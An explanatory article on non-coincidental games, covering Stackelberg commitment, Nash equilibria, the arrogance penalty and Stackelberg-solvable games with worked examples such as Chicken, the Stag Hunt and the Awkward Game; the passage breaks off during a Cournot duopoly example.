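# Non-coincidental games: why learners that act as leaders fail against copies of themselves

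## What do leading, following and equilibrium mean in a two-player game?

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a non-coincidental game is a two-player game in which, if both players use their best first-mover strategies at once, at least one of them would have done better with a different strategy. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term to explain why some learning algorithms that do well by steering an opponent do badly against copies of themselves. The underlying ideas are much older, and nearly all of them appear in one small game, Chicken.

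### Chicken and its three equilibria

Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves alone loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. Levi and colleagues put these numbers on the story, with player X's payoff first in each cell and player Y's second:

| | Y swerves | Y goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **X swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **X goes straight** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

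A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices. The payoff, which machine-learning papers usually call "reward", measures how good the outcome is for that player, and each player wants to maximize its own. In the drivers' game, a crash is a hundred times worse than losing face. For now, the drivers choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice.

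A strategy is a best response to the other player's strategy if no alternative would give a higher payoff. Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does, since swerving gives −1 rather than −100 if the other goes straight, and going straight gives 1 rather than 0 if the other swerves.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the table, both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could do better by going straight and getting 1. Nor is both going straight, because either could do better by swerving and getting −1. The two equilibria are the cells in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

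There is also a third, which needs a wider notion of strategy. A pure strategy is one definite action. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and the payoff that matters is then the expected payoff, the average over what may happen. Suppose Y swerves with probability *q*. X's expected payoffs are:

- from swerving: *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = *q* − 1
- from going straight: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−100) = 101*q* − 100

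If one of these were larger, X would simply take that action every time. X has reason to mix only when the two are equal, which means 100*q* = 99, or *q* = 0.99. The table is symmetric, so the same calculation holds for Y. In the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves with probability 0.99 and expects a payoff of −0.01. (Levi and colleagues, working from a numerical grid, get 0.989 and −0.011.)

In this equilibrium, Y swerves with probability 0.99, so X does equally well with any strategy and has no reason of its own to pick 0.99. X's 0.99 is needed to keep Y indifferent, just as Y's 0.99 keeps X indifferent. The drivers still crash, but on average only once in 10,000 meetings (0.01 × 0.01).

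The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which of the three equilibria two drivers should expect. If each driver aims for the equilibrium they like best, they crash.

### Committing first

One solution is to let one player move first. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg developed this idea in 1934 for duopoly, a market with two sellers. In Cournot's older theory, each firm picks the best quantity to produce given the other's quantity. According to Puu's *Stackelberg* (2018), Stackelberg suggested that a firm may learn how its rival reacts to every quantity and use that knowledge to find a better quantity for itself. This works as long as the rival keeps reacting that way. Basar and Olsder (1980) trace the idea's later move into control theory to work by Chen and Cruz in 1972 and Simaan and Cruz in 1973 on games that unfold over time. In that literature, the leader is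 the player with enough power to enforce its strategy on the other, the follower.

According to Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), a leader must be unable to go back on its commitment, and the follower must see that commitment before moving. In Chicken, a driver who locks the steering wheel in full view of the other driver meets both requirements. A driver who only shouts "I'm going straight" fails the first, because they would still rather swerve if the other driver kept coming, and the other driver knows this. Locking the wheel where nobody can see it fails the second, because the other driver has nothing to respond to.

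Levi and colleagues write the leader's problem in two steps. Call X's strategy *x* and Y's strategy *y*, and let $R^x(x, y)$ and $R^y(x, y)$ be their payoffs. Take X as the leader. For any *x* that X might commit to, Y's best response is

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y R^y(x, y)$$

where "arg max" means the choice of *y* that makes the expression largest. If X can work out this function in advance, then X's payoff depends on *x* alone, and X's best commitment is

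$$x^* = \arg\max_x R^x(x, y^*(x))$$

This $x^*$ is X's Stackelberg strategy. The calculation differs from the Nash one in the second formula. A player looking for a best response takes the other's strategy as fixed, whereas a leader treats the other's strategy as a consequence of its own, so X works out what Y would do in response to each strategy X could choose.

In Chicken, suppose X can commit to swerving with any probability *p*, so both pure and mixed commitments are allowed. By the indifference calculation above, Y's best response switches at *p* = 0.99.

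- If *p* is below 0.99, a crash is too likely for Y's taste and Y swerves. X gets 0 when it swerves and 1 when it goes straight, so 1 − *p* on average. This is largest at *p* = 0, where X gets 1.
- If *p* is above 0.99, Y goes straight. X gets 99*p* − 100, which is at most −1, at *p* = 1.
- If *p* is exactly 0.99, Y is indifferent. X gets 0.01 if Y swerves and −1.99 if Y goes straight.

The best of these is *p* = 0. X commits to going straight, Y swerves, and X gets 1.

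In other games, the follower may be exactly indifferent between replies, and the leader's payoff then depends on how the follower breaks the tie. The usual convention is that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call a commitment unstable if the follower has another, equally good reply that would leave the leader worse off. They prove that for almost all payoff tables, the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. In Chicken, swerving is the only best response to a driver who is certain to go straight, so Y has no tie to break.

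Conitzer points out that committing to a mixture differs from tossing a coin and committing to the result. In Chicken, suppose X commits to a 50–50 mixture and Y sees the probabilities but not the outcome. Y swerves, and X expects 0.5. If X instead tosses the coin first and shows Y the result, Y goes straight whenever the result commits X to swerving. X then gets −1 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0. Committing to going straight is better for X than either of these, but in many games the best commitment is a mixture, and it is valuable only because the follower cannot see the outcome.

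### What commitment is worth

Commitment can benefit a player, even though it removes options, because it changes what the other player does. In Chicken, X gets 1 by leading, compared with −0.01 in the mixed equilibrium. Y gets −1 instead of −0.01, so Y loses nearly as much as X gains.

Leading only settles which equilibrium the players end up in here, since "X goes straight, Y swerves" was already a Nash equilibrium without commitment. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) shows that this holds more generally. Except in degenerate games (roughly, those with accidental ties between payoffs), whenever the leader's best commitment is a pure strategy, that strategy and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The paper also shows that a player whose equilibrium strategy mixes over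 all its actions can do strictly better by committing, unless that strategy already had the best guaranteed payoff. Chicken meets the conditions for both results.

Mixed commitments can go further. Conitzer's own example is a game in which one action, Up, always pays the row player 1 more than the alternative, Down:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

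Without commitment, the row player chooses Up, the column player anticipates this and chooses Left, and both get 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player prefers Right, and the row player gets 2. If she commits to playing Down with a probability just above one half, Right is still the better reply, and her expected payoff is close to 2.5. Neither commitment outcome is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the row player would always want to switch back to Up. Merely announcing Down would fail for the same reason.

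Leading can hurt a player who has to commit to a pure strategy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, a leader who commits to Rock loses to a follower who plays Paper. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that when the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, its equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. Conitzer explains that the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in the best Nash equilibrium for it. The follower's strategy in that equilibrium is still a best response, so the leader does at least as well as before if the follower breaks ties in its favour, and it may do better by committing to a different strategy.

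All of this assumes that the other player follows.

### One leader or two

A Stackelberg equilibrium has one leader and one follower. If X leads, the equilibrium is the pair $(x^*, y^*(x^*))$, where X plays its Stackelberg strategy $x^*$ and Y plays its best response $y^*(x^*)$. In Chicken, X goes straight and Y swerves, so X gets 1 and Y gets −1. If Y leads, the roles and payoffs swap.

Now let both players do the leader's calculation. Y's Stackelberg strategy is

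$$y^* = \arg\max_y R^y(x^*(y), y)$$

where $x^*(y)$ is X's best response to *y*. Levi and colleagues call the pair $(x^*, y^*)$ the Stackelberg strategy profile, a strategy profile being simply a list with one strategy for each player. The notation invites mistakes. $y^*$ on its own is what Y does as a leader, while $y^*(x^*)$ is what Y does as a follower, and in Chicken these are opposite actions. Both players' Stackelberg strategy is to go straight, so the Stackelberg strategy profile is a crash. Each player expected 1 and gets −100.

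Both drivers calculated correctly, but each assumed that the other would observe its choice and swerve, when neither was in a position to do so. Either driver would gain 99 by swerving, so the resulting pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium, which makes Chicken non-coincidental.

According to Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, Stackelberg called a market in which both firms try to lead a "Bowley duopoly". He expected markets to keep falling back into it, because the follower earns less than the leader and will eventually make a new bid for dominance. They add that later theorists found no equilibrium in this situation because each firm wrongly takes the other for a follower. Puu describes the same case as "economic warfare", which the firm with better financial backing would presumably win. Wako and Ohta complain that economists have almost ignored the two-leader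 case, and Levi and colleagues similarly complain that researchers on Stackelberg strategies usually assume the opponent always best-responds.

That assumption is reasonable when a difference between the players determines who leads. One may compute or learn faster than the other, a case Simaan and Cruz had in mind. In the security applications that Bulinski and colleagues describe, the defender leads by committing to a randomised patrol schedule, and the attacker picks a target after observing it.

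There is no such difference between the players in self-play, where an algorithm learns or plays against a copy of itself. Self-play is a common way to train and test algorithms. Levi and colleagues also care about it because, if an algorithm fails against its own copy, a malicious opponent can wreck its performance just by running the same algorithm. Even when neither copy tries to lead, two copies that apply the same deterministic rule to Chicken's symmetric table will choose the same action, so they cannot reach either pure equilibrium, where the actions differ. The mixed equilibrium is the only one in which both players use the same strategy. Learning algorithms often start from random initial strategies, which may be enough to make two copies diverge. The exact leader's calculation has no such randomness, and in Chicken it makes both copies go straight.

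## When is a game non-coincidental?

### The definition

Levi and colleagues define a non-coincidental game as one whose Stackelberg strategy profile is not a Nash equilibrium. Every other game is coincidental. Chicken is non-coincidental because its Stackelberg profile is a crash, and each driver would have done better by swerving. It would still be non-coincidental if this were true of only one driver.

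The Stag Hunt is a coincidental game. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which a hunter can catch alone. Levi and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Y hunts stag | Y hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **X hunts stag** | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| **X hunts hare** | 8, 1 | 5, 5 |

The Stag Hunt has two pure equilibria: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. A hunter who commits to stag gets 10, because the other hunter then prefers stag too (10 rather than 8). A hunter who commits to hare gets only 5. So two leaders both hunt stag, and neither wants to switch. Each wrongly expected the other to follow, but the mistake does no harm because in this game, unlike in Chicken, a leader and a follower do the same thing.

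Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change any best response or Stackelberg strategy, so it can't move a game from one class to the other. Making the crash in Chicken milder also leaves the game in the same class, as long as crashing stays worse than losing face. Levi and colleagues also study a "Baby Chicken Game" where a crash gives −3 instead of −100. Both leaders still go straight, so the game gets the same label as the original, even though its crash is far less harmful.

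### The arrogance penalty

To put a size on the failure, Levi and colleagues compare what a leader expects with what it gets. X expects its Stackelberg baseline, which is the payoff from its Stackelberg strategy when Y best-responds:

$$R^x(x^*, y^*(x^*))$$

If Y plays its own Stackelberg strategy instead, X gets $R^x(x^*, y^*)$. The difference is X's arrogance penalty:

$$R^x(x^*, y^*(x^*)) - R^x(x^*, y^*)$$

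X does the same thing in both terms, and only Y's behaviour differs. Y's baseline and penalty are defined the same way, with the roles swapped. In Chicken each driver's penalty is 1 − (−100) = 101. In Baby Chicken it is 4, and in the Stag Hunt it is 0.

The penalty is different from what a player could gain by switching. A driver in the crash gets 101 less than expected, but could gain only 99 by swerving, since the other driver is still going straight. Whether a game is non-coincidental depends on whether this gain is positive, not on the size of the penalty. The penalty can even be negative in a non-coincidental game, as in the "Impossible Market" of Levi and colleagues, which has no Nash equilibrium and where both leaders do better than they expected.

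We can't compare penalties between players unless their payoffs share a common unit. If we double all of X's payoffs, X's penalty also doubles, even though the game is strategically the same. This is why Levi and colleagues later divide by the penalty to get welfare functions that don't depend on the units.

### Agreeing on the best equilibrium is not enough

The word "coincidental" comes from an informal description that Levi and colleagues give just before the formal definition. They observe that in many games where leading works well for both players, one player's most rewarding equilibrium coincides with the other's. This fits the Stag Hunt, where both hunters like the stag equilibrium best, and Chicken, where each driver's favourite is the other's least favourite.

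But the informal description concerns equilibria, while the formal definition concerns commitments, which need not belong to any equilibrium. Conitzer's game, where Up always pays the row player 1 more than Down, shows the difference. Its only equilibrium is Up and Left, where both players get 1. The players can't disagree about which equilibrium is best, so the game is coincidental by the informal description. Suppose both players lead, with pure commitments for simplicity. The row player commits to Down, expecting the column player to answer with Right, which would give the row player 2. The column player commits to Left, expecting the row player to answer with Up, which would give the column player 1. The result is Down and Left, where both get 0, less than in the equilibrium, and either could get 1 by switching. The game is non-coincidental by the formal definition, with penalties of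 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player.

Allowing mixed commitments changes the numbers, but the game is still non-coincidental. The row player's best commitment is then an even mixture of Up and Down, but if the column player has committed to Left, the row player would still rather play Up every time.

So a game can be non-coincidental even when both players agree on the best equilibrium. A theorem from 1980 largely settles the separate question of whether every coincidental game has an equilibrium that both players like best.

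### Stackelberg-solvable games

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1980), in *Stackelberg-solvable games and pre-play communication*, were interested in players who can talk before they play. Talking might help them to coordinate on an equilibrium, but a player might prefer to cut the conversation short by announcing a commitment. The paper asks in which games nobody has a reason to do that.

The paper defines a player's Stackelberg-point as an outcome that gives that player the highest payoff among all outcomes in which the other player is best-responding. With more than two players, the others must be in equilibrium among themselves. A game is Stackelberg-solvable if one outcome is a Stackelberg-point for every player. The paper calls such an outcome a "Stackelberg-equilibrium", which can be confusing because a Stackelberg equilibrium in the usual sense needs only one leader, so "shared Stackelberg-point"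 is a safer name.

In the Stag Hunt, "both hunt stag" is a shared Stackelberg-point. In Chicken, X's Stackelberg-point is "X goes straight, Y swerves" and Y's is the reverse, so the players share no Stackelberg-point and the game is not solvable.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that in a solvable game, the shared Stackelberg-point gives every player at least as much as any Nash equilibrium does. Let $G^x$ be the set of outcomes in which Y best-responds to X, and let $G^y$ be the set in which X best-responds to Y. Both players best-respond in a Nash equilibrium, so every Nash equilibrium lies in both sets. X's Stackelberg-point gives X the highest payoff in $G^x$, so no Nash equilibrium can give X more. The same is true for Y in $G^y$. A shared Stackelberg-point reaches both maxima, so it is at least as good for both players as every Nash equilibrium. It also lies in both sets, so it is a Nash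 equilibrium. All shared Stackelberg-points give the same payoffs, because each reaches the same two maxima.

So a game cannot be solvable if the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. In Chicken, X and Y each get 1 in the equilibrium they like best, so a shared Stackelberg-point would have to give both of them at least 1, and no cell of the table does. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet make a related point in a footnote: the payoffs that the players expect as leaders may be impossible to achieve together. In Chicken, the two drivers expect a total of 2 as leaders, but their payoffs never add up to more than 0.

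A game is non-coincidental only if the players disagree about which equilibrium is *best*. Ranking two equilibria in opposite ways doesn't make a game non-coincidental if both players prefer a third to both.

The converse of Theorem 1 fails. Conitzer's game has an equilibrium that is trivially best for both players but no shared Stackelberg-point. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet find the same in the Cournot duopoly whenever both firms produce something in equilibrium.

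Van Damme and Hurkens (1993) later reached much the same class of games by considering whether either player would want to move first. In *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, they study leaders who can commit only to pure strategies. They show that if neither player would gain by moving first at some pure equilibrium, then that equilibrium is at least as good for both players as any other pure equilibrium. This is Theorem 1 restricted to pure strategies. They assume that whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, the other is too, so a leader needn't care how the follower breaks ties. They also remark that most games have no equilibrium of this kind, but don't estimate how many.

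Their more useful addition is a warning about mixed strategies. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they don't. Van Damme and Hurkens add a third action. If both players choose it, each loses half a penny, and if only one does, each loses a whole penny. A leader who commits to heads or tails loses a penny for certain, so with pure commitments both leaders choose the third action and lose half a penny each. This is an equilibrium, and neither player would gain by moving first. But both players do better in another equilibrium, where they toss their coins and get 0 on average. So Theorem 1 covers only equilibria made up of strategies that the leaders were allowed to commit to. If players can mix but can't commit to mixtures, two leaders can agree on an outcome that is worse than another equilibrium.

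### Lying as a way of leading

The second half of the 1980 paper drops the assumption that players know each other's payoffs. Each player now reports its own payoffs, and a rule the players have agreed on picks a Nash equilibrium of the reported game. A false report can then have the same effect as a commitment.

Suppose the drivers in Chicken use such a rule, and X claims that it would rather crash than swerve. If Y reports honestly, the reported game has only one equilibrium, with X going straight and Y swerving. The rule has to pick it, and X gets 1. The lie has the same effect as locking the steering wheel. If both drivers tell this lie, the only equilibrium of the reported game is the crash.

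d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that in a solvable game, honesty is a best response to honesty, provided that the rule never picks an equilibrium when another one is better for everybody. They also prove a converse. If each player has some report that would make the rule pick that player's own Stackelberg-point, then honesty is a best response to honesty only when the rule, given honest reports, picks a shared Stackelberg-point. Both drivers have such a report in Chicken and there is no shared Stackelberg-point, so no rule of this kind can keep them both honest.

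### When the two definitions agree

A game is coincidental if its Stackelberg strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium, and solvable if it has a shared Stackelberg-point. The two conditions are equivalent when ties don't interfere, which can be shown in a few lines. Neither paper compares them, and the 2024 paper doesn't cite the 1980 one.

Assume that each player has exactly one Stackelberg strategy, and that the other player has exactly one best response to it. Then X has a single Stackelberg-point, $(x^*, y^*(x^*))$, and Y has a single Stackelberg-point, $(x^*(y^*), y^*)$. The game is solvable if and only if these are the same pair, which means that

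$$x^* = x^*(y^*) \quad \text{and} \quad y^* = y^*(x^*)$$

The left equation holds exactly when $x^*$ is X's best response to $y^*$, and the right one exactly when $y^*$ is Y's best response to $x^*$. Both hold exactly when $(x^*, y^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium. So the game is solvable if and only if it is coincidental.

Ties at other commitments, such as swerving with probability 0.99 in Chicken, don't matter. If players can commit only to pure strategies, the assumption holds in every payoff table where no player gets the same payoff in two cells.

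Under this assumption, Theorem 1 carries over to coincidental games. Every coincidental game has an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as any other, so Levi and colleagues' informal description follows from their definition. The description can't replace the definition, because Conitzer's game fits the description but isn't coincidental.

When the assumption fails, the 2024 definition may give no clear answer. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two equally good cafés, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Meeting at either café is a shared Stackelberg-point, so the game is solvable. But each friend has two equally good commitments, so the profile is an equilibrium only if they happen to choose the same café. Levi and colleagues describe the Stackelberg strategy profile as unique in almost every two-player game, but this game is an exception.

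### The Awkward Game

Ties cause more trouble when the best commitment is a mixed strategy. Levi and colleagues include a game of this sort among their examples, under the name "Awkward Game":

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **X defects** | 2, 5 | 4, 2 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because X wants to do what Y does and Y wants to do the opposite of what X does. Let X cooperate with probability *p* and Y with probability *q*.

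- Y expects 5 − 4*p* from cooperating and 2 + *p* from defecting. These are equal at *p* = 0.6, and below that Y cooperates.
- X expects 1 + 2*q* from cooperating and 4 − 2*q* from defecting. These are equal at *q* = 0.75, and below that X defects.

The only Nash equilibrium is therefore *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.75, which gives X 2.5 and Y 2.6.

If X leads with *p* below 0.6, Y cooperates and X gets 2 + *p*, which rises with *p*. Above 0.6, Y defects and X gets 4 − 3*p*, which is less than 2.2. X's best commitment is therefore *p* = 0.6, where it gets 2.6 if Y cooperates. If Y leads with *q* below 0.75, X defects and Y gets 2 + 3*q*. Above 0.75, X cooperates and Y gets less than 1.5. Y's best commitment is therefore *q* = 0.75, where it gets 4.25 if X defects.

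The Stackelberg strategy profile is (0.6, 0.75), which is also the Nash equilibrium, so the game is coincidental by the 2024 definition. Levi and colleagues, whose numerical grid gives 0.599 and 0.749, list it as a success for Stackelberg strategies, but they don't report what the leaders expected. By the calculation above, X expected 2.6 and got 2.5, and Y expected 4.25 and got 2.6, so the arrogance penalties are 0.1 and 1.65. No agreement could have given both players what they expected, because even if they could randomise jointly over the four cells, Y could get at most 4.1 when X gets 2.6.

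The game is not Stackelberg-solvable. A shared Stackelberg-point would have to be a Nash equilibrium, and the game's only Nash equilibrium gives both players less than their baselines. The proof of equivalence fails here because Y has many best responses to *p* = 0.6. X expects Y to choose the one that is best for X, which is to cooperate every time, but Y as a leader cooperates three times in four. Both are best responses, so the profile qualifies as an equilibrium even though Y doesn't do what X expected.

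This example depends on the follower breaking ties in the leader's favour. If Y defected at *p* = 0.6, X would get 2.2 instead of 2.6. The 1980 definition assumes favourable tie-breaking, since a Stackelberg-point is the leader's best outcome among *all* those in which the other player best-responds. In a footnote, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet mention an alternative in which the leader assumes the worst of the tied replies. Under that convention X has no best commitment, because it can get arbitrarily close to 2.6 but never reach it.

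A leader has good reason to be optimistic about ties, because by giving up a tiny amount it can move to a nearby commitment where the reply it wants is the only best response. For example, if X commits to *p* = 0.59, Y strictly prefers to cooperate, and X is sure of 2.59. Leonardos and Melolidakis take this argument from von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), an earlier version of the 2010 paper.

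But if both leaders play safe in this way, the game changes class. At *p* = 0.59 and *q* = 0.74, X would do better by always defecting and Y by always cooperating, so the profile is no longer a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs barely change (X gets 2.50 and Y gets 2.63), and neither player could gain more than about 0.02 by switching. Restricting the leaders to pure commitments also changes the game's class. Both then defect, X gets 4 instead of the 2 it expected, and Y gets the 2 it expected but could get 5 by switching.

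The Awkward Game isn't unusual. Bulinski and colleagues' result implies that in almost every payoff table where the leader's best commitment is mixed, that commitment leaves the follower with a tie. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that in a two-by-two game without accidental ties, a leader's best commitment is always part of some Nash equilibrium, unless one of the leader's actions is strictly worse than the other whatever the opponent does. If the only equilibrium of such a game has both players mixing, each leader's best commitment must be its equilibrium mixture, so two leaders play the equilibrium and the game is coincidental by the 2024 definition.

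Yet at least one leader will usually get less than it expects. Leonardos and Melolidakis's result on fully mixed equilibria implies that a player gains by leading unless its equilibrium mixture is also its safest, the one with the best guaranteed payoff. In the Awkward Game, X's safest mixture is *p* = 0.5, which guarantees 2.5, but its equilibrium mixture is *p* = 0.6, so X gains by leading. Ordinary Matching Pennies is an exception because tossing the coin is both the equilibrium strategy and the safest one, so leaders expect no more than they get.

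## Which familiar games are coincidental, and which are not?

We can classify any game the same way. We write down the payoffs, work out what each player would commit to as a leader, put the two commitments together, and check whether either player would rather switch. This took some algebra in the Awkward Game because the best commitments were mixtures, but it is quicker in most familiar games, where each leader's best commitment is a single action.

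### Games where the leaders' pair is an equilibrium

The Stag Hunt is a coincidental game, because two leaders both hunt stag and neither wants to switch. It is easy to mistake for a non-coincidental game because, like Chicken, it has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, and its players may fail to coordinate.

Mixed commitments don't change this. If X hunts stag with a probability *p* above 2/3, Y prefers stag too, and X gets 8 + 2*p*, which is highest at *p* = 1. When *p* is below 2/3, Y hunts hare and X gets at most 5.

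The Stag Hunt is difficult because each hunter is unsure what the other will do. Without commitments, a hunter should go for stag only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, because hare guarantees 5 while stag might bring only 1. A leader has no such doubt, because it assumes that the other hunter will follow. (Learning algorithms can still miss the stag equilibrium, because they search for the best commitment imperfectly.) Likewise, in any game with one outcome that both players strictly prefer to all the others, each leader commits to its part of that outcome, so together they reach it.

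In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners can each cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by informing. Levi and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **X defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever X commits to, Y does better by defecting. X can therefore get −3 by committing to cooperate or −2 by committing to defect, so X defects. Y reasons the same way. Both leaders get the −2 they expected, and neither could gain by switching alone, so the game is coincidental and has no arrogance penalty. The outcome is still poor, since both would get −1 if they cooperated.

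d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that a game is always Stackelberg-solvable if every player has a strictly dominant strategy, which is one that beats all alternatives whatever the others do. Commitment is useful only when it changes the other player's behaviour, and a player with a dominant strategy doesn't react to anything.

In Matching Pennies, suppose X, the player who wins if the coins match, commits to showing heads with probability *p*. Y then picks the side that makes X lose more often, and X gets −|2*p* − 1| on average. X therefore does best by tossing the coin fairly, which gives 0, and the same is true for Y. Two leaders both toss their coins, which is the game's only equilibrium.

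d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove a more general result about strictly competitive games, where whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. In these games, every Nash equilibrium is a shared Stackelberg-point. The follower's best response is also the response that hurts the leader most, so a leader can do no better than choose the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. In equilibrium, both players already use such strategies.

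Matching Pennies is coincidental only if players can commit to mixed strategies. If they can commit only to heads or tails, each leader expects to lose a penny whichever side it shows. Whatever they commit to, one of them would gain by switching, so the game is non-coincidental. Yet neither leader does worse than expected, because one loses the penny it expected to lose and the other wins one.

Levi and colleagues say that the leaders' pair is the most desirable equilibrium in all three of these games, in the Awkward Game, and in a repeated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a weak claim for most of the one-shot games, because the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies and the Awkward Game each have only one equilibrium. The Stag Hunt is the only one-shot game here in which the leaders select a better equilibrium over a worse one.

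### Games where each player has a different favourite

In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together, but X prefers Bach and Y prefers Stravinsky:

| | Y chooses Bach | Y chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **X chooses Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **X chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If X commits to Bach, Y joins and X gets 2. Likewise, Y gets 2 by committing to Stravinsky. When both commit, they go to different concerts and each gets 0. Either could get 1 by joining the other, so the game is non-coincidental, and the arrogance penalty is 2 for each.

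Two leaders fail in Bach or Stravinsky because they choose different actions, rather than the same action as in Chicken. In both games, each player's favourite equilibrium requires the other to give way. A player who gives way in Bach or Stravinsky sacrifices little, since a follower still gets 1. Both players do worse in the mixed equilibrium, where each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They miss each other five times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3.

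The Eagle Game, which Levi and colleagues introduced, is a lopsided relative of Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 4, 1 | −4, −1 |
| **X defects** | −2, −3 | 2, 3 |

Each player wants to match the other's action, but X prefers that both cooperate and Y prefers that both defect. X therefore commits to cooperating and expects 4, while Y commits to defecting and expects 3. This puts them in the top right cell, where X gets −4 and Y gets −1, so the penalties are 8 and 4. The cell is not an equilibrium, because X could gain 6 by switching alone and Y could gain 2. The action names are misleading here, because X insists on its preferred outcome by "cooperating" just as much as Y does by "defecting".

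The Ultimatum Game adds a threat. Levi and colleagues don't print its payoffs, but their results match the version in *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022). X has $10 and proposes either a fair split, $5 each, or an unfair one, $8 for X and $2 for Y. Y always accepts the fair split, so Y's strategy is only about what to do with an unfair one:

| | Y accepts an unfair split | Y rejects an unfair split |
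|---|---|---|
| **X proposes fair** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **X proposes unfair** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Y saw the proposal before deciding, a selfish Y would accept $2 rather than nothing, and X would have no reason to be fair. In this version, both players choose their strategies at the same time, so Y can also be treated as a leader who commits to a rule for answering. X commits to the unfair split and expects to get 8 because Y will accept it. Y commits to rejecting unfair splits and expects to get 5 because X will be fair. Y therefore rejects X's unfair proposal, and both get 0. X could get 5 by being fair and Y could get 2 by accepting, so the game is non-coincidental, with penalties of 8 and 5.

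Y's commitment isn't unique. Suppose Y accepts unfair splits with probability *a*. X then expects 8*a* from an unfair proposal, so X prefers to be fair as long as *a* is below 5/8. All these milder threats also give Y 5 if X follows, so Y as a leader has no reason to choose the harshest one. The choice does matter when both lead. With *a* = 0.6, X gets 4.8 on average and Y gets 1.2, so X's penalty falls from 8 to 3.2 and Y's from 5 to 3.8. But the game's class stays the same, because none of these threats is in equilibrium with an unfair proposal, to which Y's best response is to accept every time.

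The Tandem game has a whole line of equilibria to disagree about. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, describe two riders on a tandem who face opposite ways. X pedals with force *x* and Y with force *y*, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. The tandem moves smoothly only if one rider's forward pedalling matches the other's backward pedalling, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. As payoffs, this gives

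$$R^x(x, y) = -(x + y)^2 + 2x$$

$$R^y(x, y) = -(x + y)^2 + 2y$$

For any given *x*, Y's payoff is highest when −2(*x* + *y*) + 2 = 0, so Y's best response is *y* = 1 − *x*. Likewise, X's best response is *x* = 1 − *y*. Every pair of forces that adds up to 1 is therefore an equilibrium. In these equilibria, X gets 2*x* − 1 and Y gets 2*y* − 1, which add up to 0, so whatever one rider gains the other loses.

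A leader who pedals with force *x* gets 2*x* − 1 after the other rider adjusts. This payoff grows with *x*, so a leader has no best commitment if the forces are unlimited. Levi and colleagues restrict both forces to the range from −2 to 3, which they say is for numerical convenience. The leader then chooses 3 and the follower responds with −2, which gives the leader 5 and the follower −5.

If both riders lead, both choose 3. Each gets −(6)² + 6 = −30 instead of 5, a penalty of 35. Either could get −5 by switching to −2, so they are far from an equilibrium. If both chose 0.5, each would get 0.

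The size of this penalty depends on the range of allowed forces. If the forces can go from 1 − *b* to *b*, each leader expects 2*b* − 1 but gets 2*b* − 4*b*², so the penalty is 4*b*² − 1. That is 15 for *b* = 2, 35 for *b* = 3 and 399 for *b* = 10. The game is non-coincidental for every *b* above 0.5, but the choice of *b* has nothing to do with the game's story.

### A single equilibrium is not enough

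All the non-coincidental games so far in this list have several equilibria, but two leaders can collide for reasons other than failing to agree on one. This happens in Conitzer's game with Up and Down, discussed earlier, and in the market that Stackelberg himself studied.

Suppose two firms make the same product in quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂. Each firm earns a margin (price minus cost) of 12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ per unit. Firm 1's profit is *q*₁(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), and its best response is to make (12 − *q*₂)/2 units. In the only equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units at a margin of 4, for a profit of 16.

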